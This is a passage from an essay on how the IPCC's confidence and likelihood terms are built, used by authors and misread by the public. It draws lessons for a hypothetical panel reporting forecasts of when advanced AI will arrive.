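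A reader can infer that the chance of the milestone not arriving by 2030 is 50 to 70% with medium confidence and 30 to 90% with high confidence. The chance of arrival by 2035 can't be lower than the chance by 2030, so it is at least 30% with medium confidence and at least 10% with high confidence. The panel thinks arrival by 2030 is at most 50% likely, but isn't highly confident of that.

It would be a mistake to infer that the panel has endorsed 40%, the midpoint of both ranges, or that it has given odds that the right probability lies between 30 and 50%. The confidence ratings can't supply such odds because they are only ranked. "High" means more confidence than "medium", but the panel doesn't say how much more. Combining findings can also lead to mistakes. If the panel were highly confident that the milestone is likely by some date, and highly confident that governments will likely not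 have restricted AI by then, the reader could accept both statements with high confidence but could not conclude that the two events are likely to happen together. Two events with a 66% chance each may have as little as a 32% chance of happening together (0.66 + 0.66 − 1).

Bradley and colleagues connect such ranges to decisions through a rule that Hill proposed in 2013. The decision-maker first asks how much is at stake. Higher stakes call for more confidence, and the required level of confidence fixes which set of probabilities to use. The decision-maker then applies a rule for choosing under a range of probabilities. A simple one is maximin expected utility, which gives each action f the value

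V(f) = the lowest expected utility of f under any p in C

and selects the action with the highest V. In other words, it compares the worst expected result of each action.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that protection against the milestone's effects costs 60, and that going without it costs 100 if the milestone arrives by 2030 and nothing if it doesn't. A town council faces this choice in thousands of pounds and a national government in billions.

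| | Worst expected loss at 30–50% (medium confidence) | Worst expected loss at 10–70% (high confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy protection | 60 | 60 |
| Go without | 50 | 70 |

The council accepts medium confidence, so it uses the narrower range and doesn't buy protection, while the government wants high confidence, so it uses the wider range and does. Ordinary expected utility ranks the actions the same way in both cases, because multiplying every gain and loss by a million doesn't change their order. An official who settled on a probability of 40% would expect to lose 40 without protection, and would choose not to buy it at either scale.

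If a press release quoted only "30 to 50%", the government would be unprepared for a possibility that the panel had not confidently ruled out. If it quoted only "10 to 70%", the council would buy protection it didn't need by its own standards, and many readers would decide that the panel knew nothing. Choosing which range to print therefore partly determines how cautious the reader should be. Bradley and colleagues consider this a value judgment for the public and its representatives to make. They recommend reporting ranges at more than one confidence level where the evidence allows. When they wrote, they had found no case of the IPCC giving two ranges for the same outcome at two confidence levels.

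The panel supplies the ranges, and the government supplies the stakes and its own degree of caution. This division of labour is attractive for AI, where ministers may suspect that a forecaster's caution has shaped the forecast. But it depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "high confidence". Bradley and colleagues admit that there is no common scale for this and compare what is needed to the standard metre in Paris. Without such a scale, one panel could give a range of 10 to 70% with high confidence where another would give 20 to 55%, and the government in the example would buy protection if given the first range but not the second.

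### Can anyone build the sets?

Harris argues that the IPCC could not apply the model coherently, because its inventors never settled what the distributions in the sets represent. If the distributions are candidates for the true objective chances, confidence is easy to interpret as the authors' degree of belief that the true distribution lies in a given set. But the published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly reflect gaps in knowledge, so Harris thinks this reading, though coherent, doesn't fit the science.

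A more plausible reading is that each distribution is a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold after considering all the evidence. Authors rarely have even one such distribution. Harris cites a 2020 study by Sherwood and colleagues as one of the first ambitious attempts to combine the different kinds of evidence into a single distribution. That study dealt with climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied in this way for longer than almost any other quantity. Even if authors had several distributions, they would need a reason to rank some above others, and Harris knows of no principled method for doing so. They can't rank them by the amount of evidence, because every distribution rests on the same evidence.

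The authors might instead gather and sort the distributions published in individual studies. Harris considers this incoherent, because each study typically covers only part of the evidence, such as the temperature record or the climates of the distant past, and no one who knew the rest would adopt its result as their own belief. In an invented example, a claim starts at even odds, and two independent lines of evidence each favour its falsehood by four to one. Either line alone brings the probability of the claim down to 20%. Together they make the odds sixteen to one against, which is about 6%. Authors who drew a range around the two published results would report 20%, with every study in agreement, and would be wrong by a factor of more than three.

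Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) have since replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. They defend the trade-off between confidence and precision and blame opposition to it on "an overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. They say that they never committed to a particular procedure for producing confidence judgments, and that the Sixth Assessment used a version of the one their critic rejects.

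The reply weakens the charge that the model requires authors to sort fragments of evidence, but it also limits what the model can do. Without a procedure for building the sets, authors can use the model to check whether a group of findings is consistent and to work out what follows from them, but they still need another way to arrive at the ranges.

AI forecasting may be better placed than climate science on this point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Erdil each offer a forecast meant to reflect everything they know, so a panel that collected such forecasts would be comparing complete opinions. Harris's objection would still apply to a panel that treated a survey, a trend line and a simulation as rival forecasts. The panel would also still have to rank the forecasts, and it would need a better reason than its own sympathies to put Kokotajlo's distribution in the inner set and Erdil's in an outer one.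 The forecasters' past accuracy on other questions might provide that reason.

### Whether one probability is enough

Many Bayesians would say that a separate confidence rating is unnecessary because the probability should already reflect doubts about the evidence. On this view, a forecaster who distrusts the grounds for "likely" should simply choose a less extreme probability. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers without firm probabilities to keep using expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values".

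The invented government paid 60 to avoid a possible loss of 100. In expected value, that is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is at least 60%, but the panel's medium-confidence range went up to only 50%. A Bayesian would object that the government acted as if it believed something its own advisers considered rather implausible. The Bayesian would add that if a national disaster is more than a million times as bad as a local one, the government should include that in its estimate of the loss, not in the probability.

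Bradley and colleagues answer that policymakers may reasonably refuse to stake a great deal on a number based partly on guesses. They also think it reasonable to prefer a bet on the coin with 1,000 recorded tosses to the same bet on the unknown coin, even though this preference violates the standard theory. Most people would probably share it. The dispute is mainly about whether the preference is wise or biased, and more data about coins or AI won't settle that.

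For advice to governments, though, less depends on this than it seems, because a Bayesian also has a use for information about the evidence. Two equal probabilities can respond very differently to news. Take a Bayesian who begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally probable. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

For a coin that nobody has tossed, the estimated probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2. After three heads in a row, it rises to 4/5, or 80%. For a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is also 1/2, but three more heads raise it only to 504/1,005, or 50.1%. Philosophers call this resistance to new evidence "resilience".

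Resilience matters to anyone who can wait or change course. If new evidence could easily shift a 40% chance of arrival by 2030, a minister has good reason to pay for monitoring, choose measures that are easy to reverse, and review the estimate in six months. Waiting for better information gains little if the 40% is unlikely to change. A Bayesian can accept this and still deny that low confidence is a reason to act on a different probability today.

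A forecaster could state resilience in numbers, without a confidence scale. One might put the chance at 40% now and say that a year of new evidence is equally likely to move it to 20% or 60%. Another might also say 40% now, but with 38% and 42% as the equally likely figures in a year. The expected future probability has to equal the present one, since a forecaster who expected to raise the estimate on average should raise it now. Either statement would be more useful to a minister than "medium confidence". Such statements are also harder to get right, because forecasters have to predict how much the evidence will surprise them, and METR's findings in November surprised the AI Futures Project badly.

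## How IPCC authors have applied the scheme

Under the IPCC's rules, two competent teams can rate the same literature differently. Researchers have looked for these differences by counting the terms in published reports, questioning authors, and following the meetings where governments approve the text. A panel on AI arrival dates would also ask people from many fields to use the same vocabulary, and most of them would have less practice with it than climate scientists.

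### Counting the terms

Early critics of how authors used the terms relied mostly on personal experience or on a few unusual sentences. In 2017 Mach, Mastrandrea, Freeman and Field counted the terms in the summaries for policymakers and chapter executive summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Between the two assessments, authors used more terms and increasingly preferred confidence ratings. They also put fewer statements of low certainty in the summaries for policymakers. In both assessments, Working Group I used likelihood terms more than the other groups did.

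Mastrandrea and Field had helped write the 2010 guidance note, and O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, describes the whole team as IPCC insiders. The team nevertheless suggested replacing the confidence scale with terms that describe scientific understanding as limited, emerging, medium, divergent or robust. "Divergent" would suit AI arrival dates better than "low confidence" does, because readers would learn from it that experts disagree.

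In 2020, Janzwood extended the count to three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions. The study also covered the main text of the chapters. Summaries for policymakers averaged 4.3 terms per page in the Fourth Assessment and about 11 in the two 2019 special reports. Confidence ratings made up 79% to 98.5% of the terms in the three special reports' summaries. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries, as were expressions of low certainty. Authors' backgrounds also mattered. One chapter of the 1.5°C report contained 71% of the report's likelihood terms, and 42% of the report's Working Group I authors had worked on that chapter.

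A minister who reads only the summary can't tell from "medium confidence" whether the evidence is thin or the experts disagree. For AI, thin evidence would be a reason to fund more research, and disagreement a reason to hear from both sides.

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) argue that the tone of Working Group I's volume of the Fifth Assessment is remarkably conservative, given how widely scientists agree that people are changing the climate. They counted 1,979 confidence ratings and 1,212 likelihood terms in the volume, 3,191 in all. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", never exceeded 8% in the summaries or the main text. These counts can't show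 whether IPCC authors chose the right term for each finding, which weakens the argument.

But authors state their best-established findings as facts, without an uncertainty term, so the count leaves those out. It also includes every "likely range", although authors choose how wide a range to report. The same knowledge could support a narrow likely range or a wider very likely one, and only the first would be counted as cautious. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues recognise both practices and list them among the causes of the cautious tone, but these practices could equally be reasons to doubt that the count measures caution.

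Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found a similar mix of terms in the chapters and the summaries, whereas Janzwood found that the weaker terms disappeared between the chapters and the summaries. The two studies covered different reports, and Working Group I authors dominated those in the first study but were a minority in the second. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also grouped medium ratings with low ones, which may have hidden a loss of low ratings.

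In *Stance in climate science*, Poole and Hayes (2022) traced ordinary words of doubt and emphasis through all six Working Group I volumes, from 1990 to the Sixth Assessment in 2021, about 5.2 million words. "Probably" fell from 240 uses per million words to 10, and "certainly" from 44 to less than one. Twenty-one such adverbs declined consistently, and none rose consistently. Their 2021 figures for verbs such as "may" look wrong, because each is 60% of the 2013 figure, as would happen if the 2013 counts were divided by the length of the 2021 volume. The use of "may" had halved by 2013.

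IPCC authors seem to have given up informal words for doubt and for emphasis together, as one would expect if defined terms were replacing both. But the use of "probably" was already declining by 1995, five years before the first guidance, so the scheme can explain only part of the change. Poole and Hayes also point to the growth of scientific knowledge and to authors' wish to give critics less to criticize.

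### What authors take the terms to mean

For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed authors in 2018, early in the Sixth Assessment cycle. Of the physical scientists, 87% were familiar with the 2010 note's advice on confidence, and 81% said they followed it always or very often. The figures for social scientists were 64% and 53%. These percentages are uncertain because many of the 346 people who opened the survey skipped questions. Only 16 physical scientists answered these two, so 87% means 14 people. The difference between the two groups does fit the counts, in which likelihood terms are concentrated where physical scientists work.

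The survey also asked which confidence rating authors would give to various combinations of evidence and agreement. When evidence is weak and agreement is low, the 2010 note allows authors only to describe the evidence and agreement, not to give a confidence rating. Only 12% of respondents declined to give one, so most would have broken the rule that would most often restrain an AI panel.

Kause and colleagues then showed authors two likelihood terms, each with high and with medium confidence, and asked what range of probabilities best represented each phrase. An answer matched the note only if the whole range fell inside the IPCC's range for that term.

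| Phrase | IPCC range | Answers inside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

With medium confidence, authors gave wider ranges that were closer to 50%. They may not have been careless, since the IPCC has never settled how the two scales combine, and someone who reads "medium confidence" as doubt about the probability will naturally widen the range. The results for high confidence are harder to excuse. The question asked for authors' own interpretation rather than the official one, but terms are defined so that the two will match.

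Janzwood's interviews help to explain such results. They involved 14 people, including authors of four chapters in the 2019 reports and IPCC officials who trained and supported authors. Only two had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the heaviest users of likelihood terms. Most of the authors treated the grid of evidence and agreement as a formula for confidence ratings, although the note gives none. Two thought a confidence rating also showed that the author personally stood behind the finding. One team had downgraded its glacier projections to "medium confidence" instead of giving a likelihood, because the models were simple. It had not done this consistently and wasn't sure whether it should.

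Some teams wrote their sections first and added the terms later, once they knew which findings would go into the summary. The IPCC intended authors to judge the evidence before wording the finding. When authors add a rating to a finished sentence, they are probably not using it to test the claim. Authors mainly blamed time pressure, since most of them do IPCC work on evenings and weekends on top of a full-time job.

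Even a carefully chosen rating can leave readers unsure what it covers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives the example of a sentence from Working Group II's volume of the Fifth Assessment. The sentence states that the levels of warming that would trigger tipping points remain uncertain, and that the risk of crossing several of them increases with temperature. It ends with "medium confidence", which could apply to the rising risk alone or to the whole sentence. An AI panel would create the same ambiguity if it wrote, "The date of AGI is uncertain, but the chance of an early arrival is growing (medium confidence)."

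### Bargaining at approval sessions

Authors attend the sessions where governments approve each summary, and defend the science there. O'Reilly describes how delegates argued over calibrated language at the session for Working Group I's volume of the Sixth Assessment, held online from 26 July to 6 August 2021. The account relies on reports by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers such meetings.

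Saudi Arabia, which intervened most persistently, objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that people have warmed the climate. India added that confidence in human influence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. The working group's co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Delegates replaced "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land, and kept the claim unequivocal.

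In another exchange, Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the word "main" because "dominant" was not a calibrated term. It also argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". That figure corresponds to neither term on the IPCC's scale, and it appears to have been a share of the warming rather than a probability.

Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean, rather than stating it as fact. They answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a time.

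In these examples the authors kept the substance of their statements. O'Reilly's larger complaint is that Saudi Arabia demanded numbers to slow the meeting and cast doubt on statements the authors could not easily quantify, and regularly urged them to delete such statements. O'Reilly selected these examples from one session and inferred the delegates' motives. By contrast, several of the people Janzwood interviewed about the 2019 reports had the impression that approval meetings rarely dwelt on particular uncertainty terms.

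Governments may have more influence before the meeting starts. O'Reilly, drawing on Janzwood's interviews, reports that authors leave some contentious findings out of the summary because they expect a fight. One author thought that governments could reasonably ask why a summary included findings in which scientists had low confidence. A panel that applied this reasoning to AI would keep its forecasts of steady progress and drop the possibility of a very early arrival, which a government might most need to know about.

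### Whether consensus understates extremes

The best-known case is the sea-level projection in the Fourth Assessment's 2007 Summary for Policymakers, which gave a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range left out any faster flow of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica because the available models could not represent it. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that the upper end was lower than in the previous assessment, although recent observations had given scientists more reason to worry about the ice. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, which the summary did not mention. The paper argued that a group seeking consensus tends to set aside the processes it can't agree about, and that policymakers then anchor on the numbers that remain.

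They compared this with the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss using models of reactions between gases. Most researchers discounted other reactions, which turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole reported in 1985. Some had worried about those reactions, but assessments played down the doubt until the hole appeared.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and colleagues called the criticism misleading in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed to passages in the summary that described the missing ice processes in words. In their *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer and colleagues answered that readers notice numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around them. People were already citing 59 cm as the maximum without any caveat.

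Solomon and colleagues were right that the IPCC had disclosed the gap. The critics had the stronger argument about how a planner would use the table, because a town building a sea wall has to choose a height. Forecasters create the same problem when they publish a median date for AI in a table and explain in the text that their model omits something important.

*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to trace how scientists' consensus about West Antarctica broke down between the Third and Fourth Assessments. The IPCC authors no longer had an agreed answer and had no accepted way to report a disagreement as a number, so timidity alone doesn't explain the omission. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC authors could have used formal expert elicitation, or estimates based on past observations.

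In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed a more general explanation, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, and so hold alarming results to a higher standard than reassuring ones. Their cases include the West Antarctic ice sheet and Arctic ozone loss. They concluded that climate scientists, and Working Group I in particular, have underestimated at least some of the main effects of warming, and they found fewer cases of overestimation. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues add that political attacks may have made authors more cautious, an effect known as "seepage", though their count of terms could not test this.

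Much of the support for these claims comes from comparing one forecast with another. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, listed four broad assessments and six papers published since the Fourth Assessment's sea-level work, all of which concluded that the rise by 2100 could exceed one metre. Some of the blog's contributors had written papers on the list. The list shows that expert opinion extended well beyond 59 cm, but it is too early to check the forecasts against the actual rise by 2100.

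Fewer people have compared IPCC projections with outcomes. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, compared them with temperature and sea-level records up to the mid-2000s and judged the projections too low, particularly for sea level. A few years of data are a weak test of a projection for 2100. The sea-level evidence makes it credible that projections are too low where models omit relevant processes, but nobody in this debate checked a complete list of IPCC projections, chosen in advance, against what happened. Without such a list, critics can find low estimates because they looked for them.

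The argument for caution is that a false alarm would harm the IPCC more than an estimate that later proves too low. Poole and Hayes consider careful wording prudent because failed predictions would damage the IPCC's credibility. The standard example is from the Fourth Assessment, in which Working Group II wrote that Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to disappear by 2035, a date that was wrong by about three centuries. The mistake became a scandal, and IPCC authors came under pressure to take more care in the next assessment.

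However, a more restrained tone would not have prevented that mistake, because "likely by 2035" would have been just as wrong. An author needed to check where the date came from. The defence also leaves out the credibility an assessment will lose if it omits a possible disaster that then happens, as the ozone assessments could have done.

Authors can avoid both risks by keeping the main range and stating beside it what could push the outcome outside it. Working Group I did this in 2013, when it said that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level substantially above the likely range this century. The Sixth Assessment went further by adding a separate low-confidence range. An AI panel could likewise publish its central range of dates alongside the earliest date that a serious minority of its members would defend. It should not simply move every date earlier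 to correct for scientific restraint, because AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate how close the milestone is.

### Faults of the rules and faults of the institution

A small, well-paid AI panel that used the 2010 rules without government involvement would avoid some of these problems. No delegates could delay its summary, and its members would have time to rate the evidence before writing. But the scheme's own faults would remain. Its grid has no formula for turning evidence and agreement into confidence, authors differ on how to interpret the two scales when they are combined, and a rating can apply to only part of a sentence. The panel could fix some of these faults with little effort. Janzwood recommends that each team agree at the start how it will derive confidence from evidence and agreement, apply that rule throughout, and publish it in the chapter.

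Inconsistent use is more the institution's fault. The IPCC note gives review editors an important role in keeping the terms consistent. According to Janzwood, though, their main job is to ensure authors address reviewers' comments, and one interviewee suggested that they could do more to check the terms. Janzwood suggests adding an editor for uncertainty language, who would have time to do this.

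Low-confidence findings are lost for two reasons. The note tells authors to reserve low ratings for areas of major concern, and authors then leave out many of the findings that qualify because space is limited and they anticipate how governments will react. An AI panel using the scheme would have the same rule even if governments weren't involved. It could guard against the loss by requiring its summary to include the most serious outcomes that its members can't exclude, whatever the confidence rating.

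The sea-level omission owed more to the pursuit of one agreed finding than to the uncertainty terms. Under the 2010 note, authors should report improbable outcomes with severe effects, but a panel that insists on consensus could still drop them. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that smaller groups, possibly competing teams, write short, specialised reports. That would suit AI. One team could start from the trend in AI research and another from how quickly employers adopt new tools, and a minister could see how far apart their dates were.

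Leaving governments out would mean losing their backing, though. In 2013 Working Group I called it "extremely likely" that people had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. In 2021 it called it "unequivocal" that they had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, a firmer statement of a somewhat weaker claim. Carbon Brief reports that Ed Hawkins, one of the authors, could tell journalists that every government had agreed to the wording. No AI forecast has such backing, and a minister who disliked an independent panel's dates could dismiss them much more easily.

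## Experiments on how readers understand the terms

Readers could misunderstand an AI panel's report even if the panel chose every term correctly. A minister who reads that a milestone is "very likely" by 2040 may never look up the IPCC's definition of the phrase. Since 2009, psychologists have tested how readers interpret real IPCC sentences. On average, the readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

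### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. They showed the volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them altered so that "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, and then the lowest and highest probabilities it could have meant.

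One group saw only the sentences. A second group could click a button to see the IPCC's table of definitions. The other participants saw a probability range printed beside each term, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one inside it.

The table of definitions helped very little. The share of readers' ranges that fell wholly inside the IPCC's range was 6% without it and 13.5% with it. In these two groups, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", though the IPCC reserves "very unlikely" for probabilities of 10% or less. The median for "very likely" was 86%, not far below the official minimum of 90%, but a quarter of readers put it under 70%. Almost two-thirds of the readers got the order of some terms wrong.

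Budescu's team then repeated the test around the world and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. The participants read eight IPCC sentences. In half the design they were given the official table, and in the other half every sentence had the range printed next to the term. In every sample, readers' estimates were less extreme than the IPCC's definitions.

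| Term | Estimates inside the IPCC range, with the table available | Estimates inside the IPCC range, with the numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. A minister who read an AI forecast that way would think "very likely by 2040" left a 30% chance that the milestone comes later or never, at least three times what the IPCC meant. At the low end of the scale, readers overestimate the probability instead. Readers like those in Illinois would take "very unlikely before 2028" to mean about one chance in three.

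Printing the numbers doubled the share of correct interpretations for the two extreme terms and made interpretations more similar across languages. But even then, most estimates fell outside the official range.

### Words, numbers or both

The table may have failed because people rarely opened it. In the 2014 study they did so only about one time in eight, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), which tested easier ways to reach the definitions. In the 2019 study, 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. US intelligence agencies use their own scale, whose ranges don't overlap. Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one, and how often the reader's best estimate fell inside it.

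| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range shown when the mouse hovered over them | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half the people with a link or a hover box used it even once. Those who used it came closer to the official ranges, with overlaps of 44% and 49%, but still did worse than people who had the numbers in front of them. Most readers would probably miss an AI panel's definitions if they were in an annex or behind a link on a website.

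If numbers help this much, a panel might use them without the words. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Each read one invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive a crisis. The forecast used NATO's scale, in which "likely" means 60 to 90%. Readers' best estimates fell inside the right range 40% of the time with words alone, and 69% of the time with either numbers alone or words and numbers together.

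This is good evidence for using plain numbers in AI forecasts, since the words added nothing to readers' understanding. Budescu would keep the words because some readers prefer them and others prefer numbers, but the experiment didn't test those preferences. A panel that uses both should probably put the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's 2019 *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and others on the order of the two. People who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to connect it with outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. With "20% chance (unlikely)", answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one.

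A panel can also print a range narrower than the official one. In the 2009 experiment, some readers saw "very likely" with the full official range and others with a range only five percentage points wide. The readers' own ranges for the term averaged 23 points wide in the first group and 11 in the second. Readers evidently notice when a panel is more precise. A panel with good grounds for 70 to 80% should therefore print that, because "likely (66–100%)" would leave out most of what it knows.

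Another proposal is to redefine the terms to match what people already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built word scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Budescu reports that they set the boundaries using American answers from the multi-country survey and tested them on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of estimates agreed with the new scale, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

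Part of that gain comes simply from the new scale's wider ranges for the extreme terms, which let more answers count as correct. The wider ranges also mean that even a reader who understands "very likely" perfectly learns less from it. In the 2014 study, printing the IPCC's existing ranges beside the terms raised agreement by a similar amount, from 27% to 40%, without making any term vaguer.

Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on that study for the science news site SciDev.Net and found that IPCC authors disagreed about it. Shreekant Gupta, who had coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, thought the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change because, he said, officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they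 understood the terms, because an official who misreads "very likely" as 70% has no reason to object.

### Why estimates drift towards 50%

One reason readers' estimates are too low is that people use the words more loosely than the IPCC does. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that "very likely" averaged 84% in medical studies, with wide variation between people. A reader who applies that everyday meaning to an IPCC report will infer a lower probability than the IPCC intends, even though the reader has understood the ordinary English correctly.

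Another cause is that some people answer "50%" when they mean "I don't know". In Mandel and Irwin's words-only group, 23% of readers gave exactly 50% as their best estimate, compared with 5.5% of those who saw words and numbers and 2.6% of those who saw only numbers. The slider started at zero, so these readers had moved it to the middle. There were enough of them to make the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" almost the same.

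When Mandel and Irwin removed every answer within a percentage point of 50%, both medians moved into the correct ranges, although the words-only readers still gave less extreme answers than the numbers-only readers. About 11% of the words-only group had answered 50% and also given nearly identical lowest and highest values. Mandel and Irwin suspect that such people don't translate probability words into numbers at all. If so, some of the drift toward 50% comes from asking them for a number, and their answers don't mean they think the event is a toss-up.

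Experiments that Wintle and colleagues cite found that readers' interpretations drifted less from the defined range when it was written with two explicit ends ("66–100%") than with one (">66%"). Readers who see ">66%" may not realise that "likely" extends to certainty, especially when the next term up starts at 90%.

These causes and the drift itself vary from study to study. In a nationally representative American survey that Budescu's team published in 2012, the average estimates were 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", so readers barely distinguished the two. Wintle and colleagues' readers separated them more clearly, at 29% and 73%. The drift is better established for the strongest terms, such as "very likely", than for the moderate ones.

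### The trouble with "unlikely"

Readers disagree more about negative terms than about positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Readers' estimates matched the official range worst for "unlikely".

Positive phrases direct attention to reasons an event might happen, while negative phrases point away from it without naming what will happen instead, which may leave readers with less information. Wintle and colleagues also suggest that people get more practice at judging likely events, because they notice what happens more than what doesn't. Double negatives may have contributed to the 2009 result but can't explain much of it. Although half of the sentences with negative terms contained a second negative, such as a statement that storms were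 unlikely not to become stronger, Budescu, Broomell and Por found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

A negative term can also make readers more likely to think that scientists disagree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read a forecast with either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Readers gave the two phrases similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19%, but 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

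The same people looked at a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, and chose an amount to complete the forecast. Of those completing "it is unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Most participants could read the graph correctly, and they were just as likely as the others to choose such an amount.

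On the IPCC scale, Kokotajlo's earlier figure of 27% for top-expert AI by the end of 2028 would count as "unlikely". If readers interpret forecasts of dates as these participants interpreted forecasts of sea levels, many will take that to mean that no serious forecaster expects such AI by then.

Changing "unlikely" to "likely not" doesn't reliably solve this problem. In a later experiment, 802 people each read one of four versions of an IPCC warming forecast. They thought more scientists would agree with the forecast when it gave "a small probability" or a 10–33% probability of reaching 3°C than when it said warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C or "likely" not to reach it. The numerical range did as well as "a small probability".

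### Inferring confidence from likelihood

General readers seem to infer the quality of the evidence from the likelihood term. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues put forecasts into newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how solid the evidence was. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, "unlikely" made the evidence seem considerably weaker than "a small possibility" did. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

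The headlines contained no explicit confidence rating, so these readers had supplied their own. The experiment therefore leaves open whether adding "high confidence" would have corrected the impression. Even the IPCC authors whom Kause and colleagues surveyed let the confidence rating alter the probability, so untrained readers are probably no better at keeping the two scales separate. For AI, a short sentence such as "we have few data and the experts disagree" is probably safer than a rating that readers may merge with the probability.

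### Severe outcomes and prior beliefs

People can read the same word as different probabilities for different events. In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported that people read a phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was severe. This effect is hard to isolate because severe events also tend to be rare, and people give a phrase a lower number when they know the event is rare. Harris and Corner therefore tried to vary severity without varying how common the event was. One plausible reason for their result is that underestimating the chance of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it.

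Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, had worried about the opposite error, that the public might underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. They based this on their finding that speakers and listeners interpret probability words differently, in ways that depend on severity. The direction of the effect may depend on whether listeners think the speaker is already exaggerating. People suspect AI companies of exaggerating, so a panel can't assume that Harris and Corner's result will apply to AI arrival dates.

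Vagueness about an event also affects how readers interpret the terms. Participants in the 2009 experiment gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The two sentences also differed in other ways, including the severity of the events, but Budescu and colleagues advised using probability terms mainly for well-defined events, much as the InterAcademy Council did in 2010.

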